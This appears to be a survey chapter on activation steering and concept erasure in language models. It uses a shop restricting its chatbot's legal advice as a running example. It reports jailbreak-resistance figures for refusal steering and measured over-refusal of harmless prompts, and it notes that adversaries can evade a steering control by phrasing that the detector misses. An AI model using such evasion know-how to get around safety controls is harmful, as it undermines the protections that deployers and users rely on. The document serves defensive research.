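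It is less clear that general refusal needs more than five directions. The two sets of pairs differed both in the kind of refusal and in how the researchers built them, so contrasting replies may have produced worse directions than contrasting prompts. There might also be five directions that work but that none of the three methods finds. Still, the shop's developer would face the same difficulty. If the examples all contain customers asking openly about court, the resulting direction may not cover a legal opinion that the model gives without being asked while explaining a refund.

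Even a direction that steers a model well may not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent, which adjusts a vector's entries in small steps towards a chosen goal, to find one steering vector that serves four different tasks. The task depends only on the number the vector is multiplied by. One number makes replies negative in sentiment, and others produce the other three behaviours. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors in which each vector steers well for one task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

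These results show that a larger multiple of a vector doesn't always mean more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors doesn't always mean both concepts at once. Hewitt acknowledges that they don't refute the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because some other directions may still scale and add as expected. The results also don't show how often an ordinary difference-in-means vector changes meaning with strength, because Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors that do.

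One could object that such vectors are unnatural and have little to do with the concepts a model actually uses. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences in means, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. The objection has some force if the question is how models usually represent concepts, but much less if the shop wants to promise that a control is safe at a strength nobody has tested. The same applies to combinations. If the shop restricts legal and medical advice with two vectors that each passed their tests, it still needs to test them together.

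### Predicting whether a concept can be steered

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering is more effective when the differences between the paired examples point in similar directions. If one pair differs mainly in legal content and another mainly in tone, the average of their differences may represent neither well. Checking for this similarity before a long series of experiments could help a developer judge whether a direction is likely to work.

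Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such measures on six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The numerator is the squared length of the difference in means, μ. The denominator is the sum of the variances of all the entries within each set of examples. In the toy case with averages (3, 3) and (1, 1), the numerator is 8. If the variances add up to 4 in each set, the ratio is 1, and if they add up to 40 in each, it is 0.1.

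Across the models and datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as how much the model's preference for the target answer rises with each unit of steering strength. The relationship held after controlling for the layer or the dataset. In artificial data where the true direction was known, estimates with a high ratio tended to be close to it. One plausible explanation for the correlation is therefore that steering fails when the examples give a poor estimate of the direction. However, the ratio accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in steerability, and the tests did not cover free-form writing or removing a concept.

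*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a linear readout recovers a concept in a form aligned with the model's output. Over 24 families of concepts, a high score predicted that steering with the difference in means would work. If even a nonlinear readout can't recover the concept at a layer, the model doesn't yet represent it there, and no steering method can work at that layer. Scores from one model also predicted results on others, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.88, so a developer could screen concepts on a small model first.

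The outcome of steering can also be predicted once the model has started to write. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered replies covering 150 concepts and trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens whether the steering would be too weak, successful or so strong that the reply became incoherent. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier scored around 0.7 on macro-F1, an average over the three outcomes on which 1 is perfect. It is useful for finding a good steering strength quickly, but it makes too many errors to replace checking the finished replies.

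### Checks before building a control

The shop's developer should continue with a direction only if it passes these checks:

- It separates legal advice from near misses, such as warranty terms and replies that recommend a lawyer, on held-out examples from a different source than the training ones.
- A crude rule based on length, vocabulary or the source of the text does much worse on the same examples.
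- Two estimates from separate halves of the data point in nearly the same direction.
- On new prompts, adding the direction produces legal advice and removing it suppresses legal advice, while a random direction of the same length does neither.
- The effect grows steadily over the whole range of strengths the shop might use, and no unrelated behaviour appears along the way.
- It still works when the legal question comes late in a conversation, in another language, or only in the model's own reply.

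If a direction passes the first three tests but changing it doesn't affect the replies, the developer can still use it as a detector that triggers another control.

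## Changing activations while the model runs

Once the shop's developer has a direction that passes these checks, then while the model writes they can add or subtract a fixed vector, project the direction out, clamp an SAE feature or rotate the activation. To see how these operations differ, suppose an activation is h = (2, 1, 3) and the direction for legal advice is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. The activation's component along v is then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.

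### Adding or subtracting a fixed vector

The simplest operation is h ← h + λv, with the strength λ fixed in advance. The developer could use a negative λ to push the model away from legal advice, or add a refusal vector instead to make the model decline. Adding a refusal vector, as much of the security research does, leaves the legal content in the activations and changes only how the model responds to it.

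A fixed strength suits only some activations. Subtracting 3v from h gives (0.2, −1.4, 3), whose component along v is −1, so the subtraction removed more of the concept than was there. If the component had been 5, the same subtraction would have left 2. The right strength also depends on the layer. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) points out that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a vector that greatly changes an early activation may hardly affect a late one. If the strength is too high, the model's text can become incoherent.

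Adding a refusal vector to every prompt can also ruin a model's performance on harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The steered models resisted between 99% and 100% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. But Llama-3.1-8B answered only 4% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92%, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 96% to 1%.

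One remedy for overshoot is to calculate the strength separately for each activation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, train a linear probe with weights w and offset b, and use its weights, scaled to length one, as the steering vector. They then find the smallest change that brings the probe's estimated probability of the concept down to a chosen level p₀:

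ε = (s₀ − b − w·h) / ‖w‖ if the probability is above p₀, and ε = 0 otherwise

Here ε is the strength and s₀ is the probe score that corresponds to p₀. Suppose w = v and b = −1. The score for h is then 2 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Lowering the probability to 50% requires a score of 0, so ε is −1 and the new activation is (1.4, 0.2, 3). An activation with a component of 0.5 along v already has a probability below 50%, so it stays as it is.

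The better version of this method cut the average toxicity score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.18 to 0.09 on the 1,000 prompts in a test collection most likely to elicit toxic text. A vector of fixed strength cut it only to 0.16, but the two methods also used different directions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adjusting the strength. On the version without chat training, the best result was a fall from 0.41 to 0.35. The calculation guarantees only a low probe reading. Learned safe sets, which constrain activations to a region instead of a single reading, depend on a classifier in the same way.

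### Projection and its effect on other concepts

Projection removes exactly the component that is present:

h ← h − (h·v)v

In our example, we subtract 2v, which gives (0.8, −0.6, 3). The component along v is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Projection doesn't require choosing a strength, so it can't overshoot zero.

However, zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Vu and Nguyen found that harmful and harmless prompts lie on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. If the shop's ordinary conversations average −1 along the legal direction, projection would leave every activation at zero, which is somewhat more law-related than usual. The developer could avoid this by setting the component to −1 in every activation.

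Projection can also change concepts that nobody meant to touch. Suppose the direction w = (0, 1, 0) tracks the shop's returns policy, which the model must still be able to explain. The reading along w is the second entry of the activation, and projecting out v moves it from 1 to −0.6. The change in any second concept's reading is:

−(h·v)(v·w)

In this case it is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. It would be zero if the two directions were at right angles, and only −0.1 if v·w were 0.05. Legal advice and returns probably overlap more than that, because conversations about one often involve the other. Every operation that moves an activation along v has the same problem. It can also affect safety, since *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering towards other behaviours made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

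Even when an activation has a zero component along one direction, a probe can still detect the concept elsewhere in the activation. Some erasure methods therefore include a proof about what a class of probes can recover.

### Clamping an SAE feature

Clamping fixes the strength of one SAE feature at a constant and leaves the other features and the unexplained remainder as they were. If the feature has direction d and strength a, clamping it to c amounts to:

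h ← h + (c − a)d

Clamping a feature at zero is meant to remove it, and clamping it at a high value is meant to make it dominate. The SAE calculates a with its own learned weights, so a may not equal the component of h along d. Suppose d is our v, but the SAE gives the feature a strength of 1.5. Clamping it to zero gives (1.1, −0.2, 3), which still has a component of 0.5 along v. That remaining part of the concept was in other features or in the remainder, which the clamp doesn't change.

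Clamping, which sets a feature's value directly, is useful for switching on a behaviour that a prompt hasn't triggered. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) clamps refusal features because they are almost inactive on harmless prompts, so multiplying their strength does little. In its Llama model, large values soon produced degenerate text.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a clamp as a safety control. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They then looked for features that were active during a single refusal and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals. The table shows the results of clamping it at two values. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school-level maths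 problems.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Accuracy fell because the steered model gave more wrong answers; the researchers found no refusals in its exam answers. Clamping a feature for philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature also raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy by nearly nine points. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a larger or better SAE might contain a cleaner feature.

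They also compared the clamp with an instruction telling Phi-3 Mini to consider safety before it answers. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded on average 56% of the time with no control, 33% with the stronger clamp and 29% with the instruction. The instruction barely changed MMLU accuracy, but it made the model refuse many safe prompts. The shop should therefore check that a clamp works better than an instruction before accepting the clamp's side effects.

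### Rotating the activation

Rotation changes an activation's direction but keeps its length. Vu and Nguyen argue that direction matters more, because many current models rescale each activation to a standard size before every attention layer and before every layer that processes tokens separately. They rotate within a plane defined by v and a second direction u at right angles to it:

h ← h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · v + sin θ · u)

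Here p is the part of h that lies in the plane, and θ is the angle from v to which p is rotated. At 0 degrees p points along v, at 90 degrees its component along v is zero, and at 180 degrees it points opposite to v. If u = (0, 0, 1), then p is (1.2, 1.6, 3), and rotating p to 90 degrees changes h to (0.8, −0.6, 3.61).

The first two entries are the same as after projection, but the third has grown from 3 to 3.61. The rotation keeps the length constant by strengthening whatever u represents, so the choice of u matters as much as the choice of v. Vu and Nguyen estimate a refusal direction at every layer, choose the one most similar to the others as v, and derive u from how the estimates vary between layers. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic and may not work equally well for other behaviours.

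The researchers tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and changed the target angle in steps of ten degrees. The models moved smoothly between refusing harmful requests and complying with them. Rotating activations in a random plane had little effect in five of the six models. Accuracy on six shortened benchmarks mostly held steady, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees. When the researchers rotated every activation, both 3B models often produced incoherent text. Rotating only activations with a positive component along v largely prevented this.

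The table compares the operations on the same activation.

| Operation | New activation | Component along v | Reading for returns | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3.74 |
| Subtract 3v | (0.2, −1.4, 3) | −1 | −1.4 | 3.32 |
| Project out v | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | −0.6 | 3.16 |
| Clamp the feature from 1.5 to 0 | (1.1, −0.2, 3) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 3.20 |
| Rotate to 90 degrees | (0.8, −0.6, 3.61) | 0 | −0.6 | 3.74 |

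### Acting only when a condition is met

Most of the shop's conversations have nothing to do with the law, so changing their activations has drawbacks and no benefit. A conditional intervention changes activations only when a check shows that it is needed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared conditional and constant steering on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention layers. Steering every prompt towards refusal blocked 86% of harmless prompts. Steering only when a detector found harm blocked 12%, the same as with no steering, and stopped attacks as well as steering every prompt did. But the harmless prompts came from the same collection as the detector's training examples, so the rate may be higher for other prompts.

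The best-known method of this kind is conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues used to program refusals by theme. It has two vectors. The condition vector c decides whether to act, and the behaviour vector v is what the software adds:

h ← h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between that part and h. The function f equals 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. If we use the legal direction from our example as c, the similarity is 2/3.74 = 0.53, so a rule that acts above 0.4 would add the behaviour vector. Once the condition is met, the software keeps adding the vector for the rest of the reply.

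A search over the training examples chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the rule triggers above or below it. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best rule for harmful prompts acted when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048, so the harmful prompts were the ones that aligned less with the condition vector. It is safer to treat the condition as a rule that separated two sets of examples than as a measurement of harm.

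Lee and colleagues built this condition from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless instructions. They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. With the condition in place, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of the harmful prompts and 2.4% of the harmless ones. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, whose developer had trained it to refuse, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

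Developers can combine conditions into if-then rules. For example, a model can refuse if a prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, and each condition can be checked at a different layer. Rules can also suppress refusals on some themes while adding them on others, but Lee and colleagues found that such rules can interfere with each other. The shop could combine a legal condition with the account type, so the rule applies to customers but not to the legal department.

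A refusal vector is still a crude way to handle the message from the customer with the broken sofa. If the part about court triggers the rule, the model may refuse the whole message, including the part about refunds. The shop wants the model to leave out only the legal part. Subtracting the legal direction might come closer to this, but it could also weaken the explanation of the returns policy, as in the worked example.

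### Leaving harmless activations nearly unchanged

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no separate threshold. It learns a matrix Δ that turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h ← h + λΔh

Training aims to make Δh almost zero on harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r on malicious ones. It has two steps. The first collects activations from harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they have almost no component, which together approximate the null space of the harmless activations. The second uses regression to find a matrix that acts only on activation components in those directions and maps malicious activations to r.

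Suppose the third entry is zero in every harmless activation. AlphaSteer then computes the steering from the third entry alone, so a harmless activation such as (2, 1, 0) gets none. If training has mapped a third entry of 3 to the full refusal vector r, our h = (2, 1, 3) gets all of r, while (2, 1, 1) gets only a third of it because the matrix is linear. A malicious prompt therefore gets weak steering if its activation mostly resembles harmless ones, and strong steering may be applied to a harmless prompt unlike those in the training set.

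Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components as zero. The formula therefore protects harmless prompts only approximately, and only to the extent that they resemble the sample.

AlphaSteer was tested on seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions. The utility score averages results from two tests of ordinary requests and two of maths.

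| Model | Jailbreaks resisted, unsteered | With CAST | With AlphaSteer | Utility score, unsteered | With CAST | With AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 80.6% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 67.3% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 24.7% | 73.0% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer was weaker in some cases than its averages suggest, resisting only 63% of one kind of jailbreak on Llama. Later tests found larger side effects. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of 2.5 to 10.3 points on MMLU across four small models. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which uses a probe to set the steering strength for each token, reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, and especially poor results for AlphaSteer on Qwen 2.5 7B. AlphaSteer kept utility nearly unchanged in the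 original tests, but this may not hold for other models, settings or tasks.

The criticism that AlphaSteer refuses too many harmless questions is less convincing, because it added less than three percentage points to each model's refusal rate. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that AlphaSteer refused 8.8%, 4.4% and 20.8% of harmless questions on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, against 1.2%, 1.2% and 5.2% for its own method. But in the tests by Sheng and colleagues, the models already refused 7.6%, 2.8% and 18.0% without steering.

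### Deciding entry by entry

CAST and similar methods decide when to steer, but then add the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also decide which entries of the activation to change. They call these entries neurons, although they are positions in the residual stream and not the hidden units described earlier. The update is:

h ← h + α g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post) ⊙ v

Here v points away from the unwanted concept, and g(h) is the on-off decision from CAST or the probe's scaling factor from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. Each m is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so a zero in either list leaves that entry of h unchanged.

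The first list, m_sep, contains only entries that reliably distinguish examples with the concept from examples without it. The developer computes the list once, scoring each entry by its AUROC, where 0.5 means chance. With 700 examples of each kind, an entry is included only if its AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

The second list, m_post, changes at every token. For each entry, the method fits one bell curve to the values seen with the concept and another to those seen without it. The method changes an entry only if the entry's current value is more probable under the first curve than under the second.

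In our example, suppose the first entry averages 2 in legal advice and 0.5 in ordinary text, the second averages 3 and 1, and the curves are equally wide. The first entry of h is 2, which matches its legal average, so the method changes it. The second is 1, which matches its ordinary average, so the method leaves it alone. If the full change would subtract 2v, the method now subtracts only the first entry of 2v, which gives (0.8, 1, 3). Changing fewer entries reduces the side effect, since the reading for returns stays at 1, but it also leaves more of the concept in place, since the component along v is still 1.28.

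Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. For each method, they reported the strongest effect that kept two measures of general ability close to their original values. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma's continuations of test prompts were toxic. Scaling the steering with a probe reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. On Qwen, the figures were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%. Most of the improvement came from the list that changes at every token.

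GAPS was much less effective at removing topics, which is closer to what the shop needs. For seven everyday concepts, such as football and babies, the models still mentioned the concept 49% to 61% as often as they did without steering. Stronger steering could presumably remove more, but only by reducing general ability more than the researchers allowed. They also did not test GAPS against people trying to get around it.

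Single entries need not have a stable meaning, so the method relies on some of them happening to carry useful information about the concept. That seems to have been true for toxicity in these two models, but a developer would have to check again for legal advice in another model.

### When the detector fails

A condition reduces side effects by leaving some prompts alone, but the restriction is then only as reliable as the detector that triggers it. If the detector misses a legal question, the model answers without steering. An adversary who finds wording that the detector misses doesn't have to overcome the steering. AlphaSteer and GAPS have the same weakness, although their detectors are built into the formula. An activation that counts as harmless under the matrix, or as ordinary under the bell curves, gets little or no change.

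False alarms matter too, especially when legal questions are rare. Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 conversations include a legal question. A detector that triggers on 95% of those and 2% of the rest will be right 95 times and wrong 198 times. About two-thirds of the customers affected would not have asked a legal question. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more legal questions through.

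A detector can also fail on a whole class of prompts. Sheng and colleagues found that all three models they tested with CAST scored 0% on both sets of maths problems, which they attribute to the condition misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. Canesse and colleagues found that CAST lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.4 points, and by only 0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that had failed at maths. The exams differ, but the contrast suggests that the fault lay in one particular condition rather than in conditional steering itself. Testing the control on a few hundred ordinary customer questions would probably reveal a failure this large before the shop put it into use.

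Steering can fail even when detection is correct. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, CAST's condition detected harmful prompts, but the steering that followed made the model produce repetitive text instead of a refusal, and the automated judge counted that text as a successful attack. Developers therefore need to record whether the condition was met as well as what the model wrote.

A detector that reads only the customer's message also misses any legal opinion the model gives without being asked. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a second probe that monitors the reply and can stop it. The shop's probe would have to stop the reply before the opinion is complete, and it would need its own tests for missed opinions and false alarms.

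## Erasing a concept and what the mathematics guarantees

In concept erasure, the developer fits one transformation in advance and applies it to every activation, without the separate detector that a conditional control uses. There is also a proof that certain predictors cannot recover the concept from the transformed activations. How useful that proof is to the shop depends on how those predictors compare with the rest of the model.

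### Linear guardedness

Let X be an activation drawn at random from some population, such as last month's replies at layer 20, and let A be 1 if the reply contains legal advice and 0 if it doesn't. The activations are linearly guarded if no linear predictor of A, such as the score from a linear probe, has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. If 1% of replies contain legal advice, the best constant guess is a probability of 1% for every reply. The loss can be any convex measure of error, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss that developers usually use to train probes.

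*LEACE* proves that this condition holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. If the averages are equal, a linear predictor gives both groups the same average score, because its average score over a group is its score for the group's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing each group's scores with their average never increases the expected loss, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, as in the earlier example with (3, 3) for legal replies and (1, 1) for the others, a predictor whose score rises slightly in the direction of the difference has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant guess, so the activations are not guarded.

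Equal averages also mean zero covariance between the concept and every entry of the activation, because for entry i:

Cov(Xᵢ, A) = P(A = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | A = 1] − E[Xᵢ])

The covariance is zero only if the average over legal replies equals the overall average. The developer can therefore check linear guardedness on a dataset by comparing these two averages, without training probes.

### Deriving LEACE

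Many transformations make the two averages equal, including one that replaces every activation with zeros. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations. Subtract the overall average and multiply by a matrix W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. Every direction now has a variance of one, and no two entries are correlated.
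2. Project out the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction.
3. Undo the whitening, which restores the original scale and correlations.

For an activation h, the result is:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[X])

Here P is the projection onto the directions found in the second step, and W⁺ reverses W. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to:

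r(h) = h − [w·(h − E[X])] δ

LEACE measures the concept with w, which is proportional to the weights of a standard linear probe, and subtracts it along δ, the difference in means.

In the earlier example, δ is (2, 2) and, if the two groups are equally common, the overall average is also (2, 2). If the two entries are uncorrelated within each group, with variances of 1 and 4, then w is (0.4, 0.1). The activation (3, 7) differs from the overall average by (1, 5), so its reading is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. LEACE subtracts 0.9 × (2, 2) = (1.8, 1.8) from the activation, leaving (1.2, 5.2). Plain projection would subtract (3, 3), mostly because of the second entry, which varies for unrelated reasons. Both methods move the two group averages to (2, 2), but the average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for projection.

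### Erasing part of speech from language models

*LEACE* tested the method on seven language models by erasing information about each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer. The experiment fitted the first layer's transformation, ran the altered activations through that layer, fitted the next transformation on the output, and so on. The transformations cannot all be fitted on the unaltered model, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. The experiment used about four million tokens for fitting and as many for testing.

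The table gives results for four of the models, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Unaltered | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
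| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the damage came from which directions the researchers erased, not how many. An older linear method that doesn't adjust for correlations between entries did more damage, raising LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits.

A model needs part of speech for nearly every word, so erasing a narrower concept might harm its predictions much less. But three of the four Pythia models predicted worse than the predictor that ignores context, so the erasure must have disrupted more than their knowledge of grammar. The researchers call for tests on narrower concepts that also check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. The shop would need that evidence for the concept of legal advice.

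### Four points that linear erasure leaves unchanged

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the customer expects to win in court and −1 if they expect to lose. The second is 1 if the reply predicts a win and −1 if it predicts a loss. All four combinations are equally common. The shop wants to erase the concept "the reply agrees with the customer", which is present when the signs match.

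| Activation | Concept | Product of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Present | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | Present | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Absent | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | Absent | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) both with and without the concept. The activations are therefore already linearly guarded, and LEACE returns each one unchanged. But the product of an activation's two entries still shows with certainty whether the concept is present.

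The next layer of a language model could easily compute it with two of its thousands of hidden units. Many networks use hidden units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. If one such unit receives the sum of the two entries and another receives the negative of that sum, their outputs add up to 2 when the signs match and to 0 when they don't.

A linear rule can still beat a constant guess here if we measure accuracy. Predicting agreement only when the sum exceeds 1 is right for three of the four points, while a constant guess is right for two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't one. A developer who promises that no linear classifier beats a constant guess should therefore state how error is measured.

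In practice, concepts often survive linear erasure in a nonlinear form, at least in image models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to the output of four image models for 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new images, linear attackers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

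### Predictors stacked on erased activations

Developers often erase a concept from a model's activations and then train a classifier on the edited activations for another task. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied whether that classifier's decisions can still leak the concept in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They call activations log-linearly guarded if a log-linear model, which turns linear scores into probabilities, cannot predict the concept from them.

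They prove that a yes-or-no classifier can leak no more than a linear rule could extract directly, because a simple rule applied to the output of a linear threshold is itself a linear threshold. However, the proof requires guardedness against predictors that give only two fixed levels of confidence, and equal averages do not guarantee this. The four points fail the condition because of the rule that gets three of them right.

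With more than two classes, the protection can disappear entirely. For the four points, give a classifier these linear scores:

x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂

The highest score identifies which of the four points the activation is, and therefore whether the concept is present. Picking the highest score is a nonlinear operation, even though each score is linear.

A language model ends with the same kind of choice, among tens of thousands of tokens. The token scores are linear in the activation, but choosing a token from them is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed this out to correct earlier work, which had argued that the last step could not recover a linearly erased concept because the step was linear. So even if legal advice were erased just before the last step, the chosen token could still be related to it.

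They tested this on short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model, after removing gender with a linear method. Classifiers with four to eight classes recovered gender perfectly, but those classes had been trained to reveal it, so an ordinary classifier may leak much less. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender through their decisions.

### How much information perfect erasure must remove

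A stronger goal is to prevent every predictor, linear or not, from recovering the concept A. Let Z be the activation after erasure. The mutual information I(Z;A) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about A. Perfect erasure means that I(Z;A) is zero, so Z and A are statistically independent. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a ceiling on what can remain:

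I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

The right-hand side is the information left in X for someone who already knows the concept. The bound rests on these assumptions:

- The eraser works from the activation alone, without seeing the concept label.
- Activations, erased activations and concept labels each have a finite number of possible values.
- No activation occurs both with and without the concept.
- There are more possible activations than concept labels.

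The proof is short. Since the eraser sees only X, the label gives no further information about Z to someone who knows X. We can therefore split the information that Z carries about X into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, and the second cannot exceed H(X|A).

Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, of which 1 to 4 contain legal advice and 5 to 8 do not. Identifying one of eight takes 3 bits. Knowing whether the input contains legal advice leaves four possibilities, and identifying one of four takes 2 bits. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most 2 of the original 3 bits. It can reach this limit by giving inputs 1 and 5 one code, 2 and 6 another, 3 and 7 a third, and 4 and 8 a fourth. Each code leaves two equally likely inputs, one with legal advice and one without, so it doesn't reveal whether the input contains legal advice.

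Under these assumptions, the ceiling is never more than one bit below the original information for any yes-or-no concept, even if the activation has thousands of entries. But the ceiling doesn't measure whether the rest of the model can use what remains. Pairing input 1 with input 5 is arbitrary, and later layers trained on ordinary activations would not have learned to interpret the shared code. The ceiling also isn't always reachable. The paper's method reaches it by pairing activations that have the concept one to one with activations that lack it, which requires both groups to have the same pattern of probabilities.

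To build such a code, the developer must also know which inputs contain legal advice. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, since in the worst case the concept could be encrypted. If so, perfect erasure would depend on recognising the concept as much as a conditional control does.

### The measured cost of nonlinear guarding

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much usefulness is lost as nonlinear predictors become less able to recover a concept. Its method, Obliviator, trains a series of small neural networks that gradually reduce the statistical dependence between the representation and the concept while trying to preserve everything else. At each stage, the researchers trained ten nonlinear attackers and recorded the best one's accuracy. In the main tests with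 BERT, Obliviator brought attackers close to chance, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above it.

The loss in task accuracy depended heavily on how closely the concept was linked to the task. In one experiment, the task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the concept was the author's race, which the dataset infers from dialect. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets and the share of sad tweets that were in African-American English, keeping the sum of the two shares at 100%. The table gives task accuracy as Obliviator weakened the best attacker.

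| Share of happy tweets in the dialect | No erasure | Attacker at 75% | Attacker at 65% | Attacker at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure barely reduced the classifier's accuracy when dialect and mood were unrelated, but left it only a little better than chance when the link was strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. Some loss would be unavoidable even with a perfect estimate, because if 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in one dialect, anyone who knows the mood can guess the dialect with 80% accuracy. Legal advice and the returns policy are probably linked in the shop's conversations too, so thoroughly erasing one is likely to damage the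 other.

Erasure may remove less useful information from better models. On the biographies, Obliviator preserved more information about professions in representations from newer Llama and DeepSeek models than in those from BERT. But Obliviator has no proof of complete erasure, and its measured success depends on the attackers. In one comparison with a simpler eraser, the neural-network attackers performed at chance while another type of classifier reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well, which showed that they had previously failed to detect information that was still there.

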